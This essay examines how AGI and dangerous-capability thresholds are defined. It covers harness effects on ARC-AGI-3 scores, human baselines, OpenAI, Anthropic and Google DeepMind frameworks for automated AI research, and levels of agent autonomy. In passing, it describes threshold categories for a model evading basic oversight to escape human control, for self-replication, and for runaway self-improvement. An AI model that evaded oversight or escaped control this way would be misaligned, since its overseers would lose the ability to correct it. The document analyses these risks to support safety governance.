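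On one set of puzzles, those crowd-workers averaged 64%. The foundation prefers to point out that 99% of the same puzzles were solved by at least one worker in ten. That figure is much less impressive than it sounds, because even if only three people in ten can solve a puzzle, a group of ten has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of including someone who solves it. "Humans can do this" often describes what a group can do, and a typical member would do much worse.

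### The machine's harness

At launch, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The foundation gave them all the same short prompt and no tools, to measure how they dealt with games nobody had prepared them for. It had evidence that a specially built harness could spoil this measurement. Researchers at Duke University had built one while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The harness evidently contained strategies that suited only some games.

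OpenAI raised a different problem in July 2026. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had to work out each game afresh at every turn. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps earlier reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text.

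François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he considers settings fair if they are open to every customer and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use its own settings, but thought it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

ARC Prize now reports results with both a standard harness and a "provider adapter" suited to the developer's models. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The gap was similar in November for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, according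 to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

For the first Astra, the harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort without it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out. It also notes that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used scores from different harnesses, and TNW admits that it had printed them without saying so. Under the standard harness the gap was still very large, at 62.7% to 7.8%.

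A change of harness can reverse the order of two models. Another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

It isn't obvious which harness allows a fairer comparison with people. A person playing the games remembers what they were thinking ten moves ago, while the standard harness doesn't let the model keep its earlier reasoning. But the model can write notes, and the human players had no scratch pad. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. However, customers use OpenAI's models with the settings that the adapter preserves, so results with the adapter probably better reflect what the product can do.

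Comparing efficiency also requires a unit. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". Astra (with the adapter, at maximum effort) used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

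### People with better tools

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols. The human players could not run code, so ARC Prize treats this result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Burnell and colleagues propose to fix this by giving people and machines the same tools. That would be fairer, but it would also favor programmers among the people tested, since most members of the public can't write a maze solver. A test of exploring unfamiliar games would become partly a test of programming, for the people as well as the machine.

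Giving experts equal tools also makes the baseline depend on the date. Suppose that accountants score 88 on Heron's tax test with the software of 2026, and 95 two years later, once their software includes a good AI model. A system that scores 90 in both years would be human-level in 2026 and below human level in 2028. Freezing the tools at one date, as Genewein and colleagues do, keeps the baseline fixed, but it gradually stops representing the experts whom employers can hire.

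People already work with AI assistance. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only things he could do on his own, but did them faster, so he got more done. Astra had matched or beaten human speed if "human" means Goertzel alone, but not if it means Goertzel with Astra.

### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Even with a perfect human baseline, a test might not measure the same ability in humans and machines. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability get the same results whichever group they belong to. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of work on human tests has made them easy to repeat, but doesn't establish that they measure the same property in a machine. He regards it as an open question whether a score means the same thing for systems of different designs, and whether they are tested with comparable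 memory, tools and prompting.

Repeating a list of digits is a standard test of short-term memory. Someone who can repeat a very long list probably has a good memory in other ways. But a language model can repeat thousands of digits because the list is still in its input, so we can infer almost nothing from this about whether it will remember a client next week.

In a trial competition for ARC-AGI-3 in July and August 2025, entrants could study three public games, and the foundation then scored their programs on three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture on the screen. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the states it had seen. Both programs tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. A person who completed 18 levels would almost certainly have worked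 out the rules of the games, but StochasticGoose completed them mainly by searching.

The foundation had expected that counting actions would expose this, because a program that searches takes more actions than a person who understands. That holds for brute-force programs, but the newest models showed a different pattern. Once Astra had worked out how a game operated, it generally played about as efficiently as people do, and the foundation found compact descriptions of the rules, the positions of objects and the plan in Astra's notes. So the score may mean roughly the same thing for Astra as for a person, at least on these games, but something else for StochasticGoose.

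Abilities may also not divide up in machines as they do in people. A person with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do maths, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models don't separate language and reasoning as cleanly. If he is right, a test that isolates reasoning in people by keeping the language simple may not isolate any single ability in a model. This argument is based on how the systems work, and an experiment could still show that scores follow similar patterns in models and people. Burnell and colleagues treat the risk as one of the main sources of uncertainty in any cognitive profile.

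### The dispute over whether AGI had arrived

In September 2026 these choices became the subject of public argument. Brockman said in an interview about GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived." Neither defined AGI. The AGI Society responded to both claims by comparing Astra with proposed tests.

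Astra's results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. It also distinguished Astra from related models. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. An AI company can therefore show an ability that the product it calls AGI hasn't shown.

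Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had written with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They had agreed that a system's ability to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks range from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to writing a book of Pulitzer standard and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Almost any adult can follow the film, but hardly anyone has written such a book or made such a discovery. No single person is likely to manage eight of the ten, so the list sets a much higher standard than "as capable as a person". Its merit is that two people who disagree about AI wrote it down in advance.

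In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra a genuine advance, but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and said that success on ARC-AGI was no proof of AGI. ARC Prize, which makes the test, agreed. In April it had cited its dataset as evidence that "We do not yet have AGI." By September the gap in that dataset had closed, but ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI because the test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the real world.

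This looks like moving the goalposts, a charge with a long history. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people dismiss a skill as mere mechanism once a machine has it. This happened with chess after 1997, and GPT-4.5 received little news coverage when it passed the Turing test in 2025. The charge is mostly unfair for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Failing a test can rule out AGI even if passing it isn't enough to prove AGI, just as a driving theory test can rule people out but can't show that someone drives well. Still, the April announcement gave the missing score much more weight than the foundation later gave the score itself.

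### One claim under six definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for settling such arguments, or at least finding out what they are about. It grades a definition on five points: whether anyone can test it, how much generality it requires, whether it is explicit about autonomy, how precisely it specifies the reference group, and how stable its rules are. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from it, who certifies the result, and who may revise it.

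He then considers the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, which is his reconstruction of an argument common between 2023 and 2025. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he checks the claim against five families of definition and against the position that no single definition is possible.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict on the claim |
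|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better output on chosen tasks | Certifiable, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing paid human labour | Undecided without evidence of wide replacement |
| Capability levels | A place on a grid, as in Levels of AGI | Not certified; the systems were "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | A full profile of mental abilities | Not certified; long-term memory was too weak |
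| Skill acquisition | Learning new tasks efficiently | Not certified; the best 2025 competition entry got 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| No single definition | Nothing | No verdict |

The claim therefore holds under only one family. Aguilera Briones traces its appeal to the phrase "a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but require a system to match that adult across the whole range of abilities. Supporters of the claim keep the demanding label but require a system only to outperform the adult on many tasks, which lets them choose the tasks after seeing what the systems can do.

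Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply that the stricter families set the wrong standard. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem perverse to also require humanlike memory or success at contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force. But he answers that it is an argument for preferring one definition over another, and that supporters should make it openly and disclose what they would gain.

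He chose the definitions, sorted them into families and graded them all himself, and he calls the result a demonstration that still needs independent testing. Part of it is also out of date. Under skill acquisition, a score of 24% counted against the claim. GPT-6 has since scored 95.0% on a different set of puzzles from the same series, so that verdict has lost its main support. The economic verdict still depends on evidence about jobs, which puzzle scores don't provide.

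### Whether "human-level" is a property at all

Majumdar (2026) makes a more radical objection in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "human-level intelligence" is "a sociological comparison" and doesn't define a formal property, however carefully anyone measures people. Humans vary so much in ability, culture, schooling and tools that there is no standard human to compare with. Even if one existed, a standard human would be a poor model of generality, because people are good at the tasks their surroundings prepared them for and bad at others that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic.

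His alternative is a statement with blanks to fill in, written AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). Whether an agent A counts as AGI depends on a family of tasks T, on how often each task comes up (the distribution μ), on how performance is scored (Π), and on a budget B of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. Generality is then the average score over tasks drawn from μ:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with each task τ drawn from μ

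On this view, calling a system AGI without specifying what "human-level" means is worse than making a false claim, because the statement is undefined.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI. Suppose the definition requires a system to pass 90% of tasks and Heron passes 90.5%. If one task in a hundred, chosen at random, is replaced with a task that Heron fails, its pass rate falls to 0.99 × 90.5% ≈ 89.6%, and it no longer counts as AGI. Another result is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI, though people can still collect good evidence about a particular system by testing it.

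One reply is that a vague standard can still be useful for systems far from the threshold. "Tall" has no exact threshold either, but people readily agree that most professional basketball players are tall. Majumdar's own mathematics partly supports this reply. One of his measures of the difference between two task mixes is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of tasks. Switching from one mix to the other can't change a system's pass rate by more than this distance. If the threshold is 90% and a system passes 50% of tasks, someone would have to replace at least 40% of the mix for the system to reach the threshold. By this measure, very small changes to the mix can change the result only for a system that is almost exactly at the threshold.

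The models of March 2026 scored 0.5% or less on those games under the standard harness, so they would have fallen short whether the comparison was with the second-best player, the median finisher or the average tester. Ranking them below people under those conditions therefore doesn't require an exact definition of "human-level".

The reply is weaker when one choice affects every task. Changing the harness changed Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game by 97 points. Slightly rewording every question in a test might have a similar effect on a brittle system, and Majumdar allows for this with a second measure of distance, which counts how far each task has moved. A system can also be near the human-level threshold. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness was well below the human baseline of 100%, but above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester on a public set of games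 that the foundation describes as easier.

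## How is a level defined by what a system can do?

A functional definition leaves some details unspecified, even though it names a result and so seems to avoid the question of which people to compare a system with. For example, two security engineers could agree that Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, "can break into a hospital network" and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

### The six parts of a functional definition

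The first blank is the outcome, which could be as small as reading one patient's file or as large as shutting down every computer on the wards for a week. The second is the target or setting, such as a small clinic with ten-year-old software or a large hospital with security staff on duty. The third is human help, which ranges from an expert guiding every step to a stranger typing one sentence. The definition also needs a success rate, a cost, and a comparison with what the same people could have done without the system. If a criminal gang can already rent software that does the job for the same price, Heron adds very little.

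The success rate that a level should require depends on the harm. An attacker can try many hospitals and needs only one break-in. If Heron succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, fifty attempts give it about a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) and cost $10,000 at $200 each. A system that runs a power station needs a far higher success rate, because a 5% chance of failure each day would mean a failure about every three weeks.

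A published threshold shows how much the blanks matter. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed a red line under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 participants tried to make such concerns more definite. One of its thresholds covers AI agents that could "rapidly" reach "catastrophic capabilities" with only "little compute" and "little human assistance". The paper explains each of those terms but leaves three of the threshold's six parts open. The entries marked "invented" in this table fill those gaps.

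| Part | Original wording | Completed version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "rapidly", "catastrophic capabilities" | Within about a year, AI that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people |
| Setting | none | The computers of a leading AI developer (invented) |
| Human help | "little human assistance" | A handful of people with generic technical skills |
| Success rate | none | One attempt in two (invented) |
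| Cost | "little compute" | Less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time |
| Comparison | none | Without AI agents, the same people would need more than ten years (invented) |

Most readers would probably not guess that "little compute" allows nearly 100 times as much as the leading developers use. The success rate is also debatable. Someone worried about thieves stealing the model might want the threshold to apply if it succeeds in one attempt in a hundred. Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", which is a fair reason to leave some details unspecified. A company that promises to stop work at a threshold has less excuse for leaving them out.

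### Working back from a harm

Companies usually set a level by starting with a disaster and working out what a model would have to do to cause it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then setting each critical level at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow one of them.

A capability threshold depends on the attacker as well as the harm. Suppose the harm is a gang shutting down a region's hospitals for ransom. The gang has to choose targets, find a flaw in their software, write a program that exploits it, spread through the network undetected, and collect the money. If the gang can already do everything except find new flaws and spread undetected, a model reaches the threshold when it can supply those two abilities. An amateur would need the model to supply all five, while an intelligence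 agency might need none of them.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses this reasoning for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats scarce expertise as the main barrier. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that a model would have to understand the setting it runs in and get around basic oversight to escape human control, so its "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level requires both abilities.

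OpenAI applies a filter before it sets any threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an area of ability gets thresholds only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path to the harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track it.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about with existing tools.
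- It is immediate, or people have no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI suggests judging "net new" against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares misuse with a baseline that has no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline is useful because it captures gains that build up across releases. If each model makes attackers 20% more effective than the previous one did, no single release looks alarming, but four releases together more than double their effectiveness (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). But the comparison gets harder to make every year, because testers have to find or imagine people who work as they did in 2021.

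### The three frameworks in December 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Areas with thresholds | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
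| Names of levels | High, Critical | Thresholds with no numbered levels | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
| Main response | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well | Company plans, public risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry | Assessment of the remaining risk, plus a written safety case at critical levels |

OpenAI's High level covers abilities that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and its Critical level covers abilities that open a new route. In biology and chemistry, High means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework split up the earlier "Model Autonomy" category. Self-improvement became a tracked category with its own thresholds. Acting independently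 for long periods and surviving and replicating without human help became research categories, which don't have thresholds yet.

Version 2 also dropped persuasion because OpenAI judged that it didn't fit the criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He also asked OpenAI's own model o3, and its answer was to reinstate persuasion at least as a research category. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", now allowed for looser requirements if a rival had already released a similar model.

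Version 2 of the framework is old for a document about AI, and OpenAI has promised to "evolve" it. The promise appears in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after a security incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from early October to 9 November don't include a new version.

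Anthropic has changed its policy more often and more deeply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3.0, in February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and didn't promise to do the latter unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold now commits the company to less. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

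Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added Tracked Capability Levels, for harms that are significant but less than severe, and merged AI research and misalignment into one area. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed the new levels but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The wording of some levels supports that criticism. The critical level for cyberattacks requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This specifies a comparison and an amount of harm, but no target, success rate, cost or limit on human help, so deciding whether a system meets the level depends almost entirely on the people who interpret it.

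### Thresholds for automated AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that does AI research, because such a system could lead to AI reaching every other threshold sooner. The companies word this threshold quite differently.

| Threshold | Wording | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to 2024 | Stronger security |
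| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time, "sustainably for several months" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress runs at "double the rate" | Ambitious security projects, logging and analysis of all critical development work, published risk reports |
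| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

Some of these thresholds describe replacing researchers and others describe faster progress. A system could meet either kind without the other. A model that could do all the work of Anthropic's researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's first condition, but probably not Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires comparable costs. The model also might not speed up progress if the company was already short of computing power for experiments.

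Anthropic gives the most exact definition of faster progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic added this definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could also have meant doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity is much easier than doubling progress, because progress also depends on computing power.

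In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to address a harder case. In this hypothetical, the fastest sustained progress before AI helped with research was 9-fold a year. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the next year would bring only a 3-fold gain without AI, but AI tools bring it back to 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because a 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains in one year. This does not meet the revised threshold, which requires progress to be double the old record as well as double what it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may stay steady, whereas the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

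Whether a model meets Anthropic's second condition therefore depends on the company and the year as well as the model. The same model could meet it at a company with plenty of computing power but not at one with little. Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends even more on circumstances. It applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so a model that its developers never used could not reach it, however capable it was.

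In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). In August, the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version of that report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

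In November METR published its own assessment, based on access to internal data. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion review of Anthropic's August report, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

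Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. The statement that "Anthropic has crossed the automated research threshold" therefore doesn't describe a model.

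### The people inside functional thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold refers to a mid-career research engineer, so it raises the same questions as "human-level". OpenAI doesn't specify how many years of experience count as mid-career, whether the engineer works at OpenAI's own standard, or how much such an assistant helps. Suppose the assistant lets each researcher get 1.5 times as much done and, for simplicity, that progress grows with the square root of the product of research work and computing power. With computing power unchanged, progress would be only √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times as fast. If the assistant instead made each researcher four times as productive, progress would double, and a model at OpenAI's High level would cause the acceleration that Anthropic reserves for its top research threshold.

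Most of the other thresholds also refer to people. OpenAI measures help with known weapons by what it adds for a "novice", which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its "superhuman" research scientist presumably has to outperform human scientists, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that means a typical scientist, the best one or a whole laboratory. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean that the system can replace each team individually. Anthropic's "entire set" of researchers also includes coordination between teams, which may be the hardest part to automate.

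Burnell and colleagues compare a system's mental abilities with those of a sample of adults, whereas OpenAI's threshold uses a human comparison to describe how much difference an assistant would make to the company's research. A system could make that difference even if it were nothing like an engineer. For example, it might write code a hundred times faster than any engineer but need a researcher to choose every experiment.

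Clymer and colleagues offer a cleverer test of whether AI agents do most of a laboratory's research and engineering. The agents meet it if losing them would reduce the laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. This test doesn't require describing an imaginary assistant. Managers could estimate the effect of losing the agents by switching them off for a few teams for a week, but they would have to guess the effect of the layoffs. The test also partly measures how much engineers depend on the agents. Engineers who have stopped writing their own code would lose more productivity without the agents than they would have two years earlier, even if the agents had not improved.

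### The case against OpenAI's Critical threshold

The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three main objections to the Critical self-improvement threshold: it takes effect too late, OpenAI certifies itself, and nobody can measure it.

The criticism that the condition would be met too late is mostly right. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would produce 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition was met. The post's estimate is about three years. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, so six months would allow about six such steps. At Anthropic's doubled rate, six months would bring only one year of progress.

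OpenAI's text does contain some earlier protection. The High threshold comes before Critical, at the stage when OpenAI says self-improvement may be starting to accelerate. But for self-improvement, High requires only stronger security, and work on the next model can continue. A model can also reach Critical by being a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI labels the "leading" indicator. The post argues that this is also too late, because the model would already be better at AI research than the best people. OpenAI calls the condition containing "sustainably" a "lagging indicator", so it is hard to read that word as letting OpenAI act once it expects the pace to last.

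The framework's text supports the criticism about certification. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 safety report with no outside evaluators, while several outside bodies had tested the model in biology and cybersecurity.

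OpenAI has since let in more outsiders. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. The stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the assessments may not cover the self-improvement threshold. The post asks that outsiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which goes much further than letting them examine it.

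The complaint about measurement is the most damaging, because measurability is one of OpenAI's own five criteria. The framework gives an example of a generational improvement but no way to tell whether a later improvement is equally large, and it doesn't define "several months" or "superhuman". The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast training algorithms improve, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that the estimate might be too uncertain to reveal a fivefold acceleration.

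That last step doesn't quite follow. The interval spans a factor of about three, which could hide a doubling more easily than a fivefold increase. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, likewise doesn't settle whether a twofold threshold has been met, but it would rule out a fivefold increase. An earlier threshold is therefore harder to measure, so a critic who wants OpenAI's to be both earlier and clearer has to trade one for the other. Setting it earlier seems more important, since the later threshold may leave no time to act.

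The post instead proposes halting development when METR's time horizon reaches two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, here 50%. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The proposal is far more definite than OpenAI's wording, but it again measures AI against humans, and it doesn't specify whether the two months are working time or calendar time. Two months of working time is about 340 hours, while two calendar months are about 1,440. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, as the post assumes, it would reach the higher threshold about seven months after the lower one.

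The post also objects to what it calls an escape hatch, which lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. The objection is fair, but it also applies to other developers. Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and Anthropic makes some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

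OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to the post. In August, it responded to the security incident and Astra's cyber abilities by promising to revise the framework, but it left the self-improvement threshold unchanged.

### What functional definitions cost

Levels defined by working back from a harm cover only harms that someone has already thought of. OpenAI's first criterion requires a causal path to the harm, and its fifth excludes damage that builds up slowly while people still have ways to repair it. The levels also depend on which harms a company includes. OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory critical level for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A broad cognitive profile might show a jump in social cognition before anyone had worked out what harm it could do.

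Developers don't always measure the harms they foresee. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

The number of definitions also grows, because each new attacker, target or kind of harm can require another threshold with its own tests and baseline. OpenAI has six thresholds across three areas, and these contain ten separate conditions because several thresholds can be met in more than one way. Google DeepMind has five critical levels and two tracked ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with policies of this kind.

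There is no sensible way to combine levels from different domains into one overall level. If one model is High in biology and another is High in cybersecurity, the labels don't show which is more advanced. They also don't capture progress between thresholds, since a model that just misses High gets the same result as one far below it. Anthropic planned to define each new safety level by the time its models reached the previous one. It dropped this plan in 2025 because, it wrote, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

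## What would levels based on autonomy, self-maintenance and hardware design look like?

Functional levels can rank AI systems by how little they need people, instead of starting from particular harms as company thresholds do. The three abilities that matter most for such a ranking are acting without supervision, keeping themselves running, and designing and making the hardware they run on. By December 2026, AI systems were much better at acting without supervision than at the other two.

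### Levels of autonomy

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels for self-driving cars to AI agents in general. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Its levels describe how much the principal, the person or group directing the agent, still has to do.

| Level | What the agent does | What the principal does |
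|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Only what the principal dictates | Directs every action |
| A.1 Restricted | A single automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 Partial | A range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take over at any time |
| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 High | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the agent outside those circumstances |
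| A.5 Full | All tasks | Nothing |

The lower levels work only if the principal takes over when needed. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when they had to do this. If the user of an A.2 agent makes this mistake, the agent is running unsupervised despite its A.2 rating.

A high autonomy level doesn't mean an agent is capable. A spam filter that sorts mail for years without anyone checking seems to be A.5, because it does all of its tasks alone. A system that designs new drugs but needs a chemist's decision at each critical point would be A.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore also grade agents on generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy, which is how much they can change the world. Efficacy depends on the agent's impact and the environment it acts in.

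| Environment | No impact (observes only) | Minor impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a simulated environment, such as a game, operators can often reset everything. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical one, it acts on objects directly. Software that acts on other software doesn't fit well into any of these categories. If Heron, the imaginary system from earlier, erases a hospital's appointment records, it does real damage without anyone carrying out its instructions or any object being moved. This gap matters because many of today's agents work this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as initial guidance that needs more work.

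The same model can change level when its tools change. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades has to work through its clients. If someone connects it to an exchange, it can trade millions of dollars by itself, though it knows no more about markets than before. The levels are therefore useful for deciding how closely to supervise a particular product, but they are a poor measure of progress in AI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider the top level, full autonomy, undesirable unless the agent is robustly aligned and both its capabilities and its effects are tightly limited.

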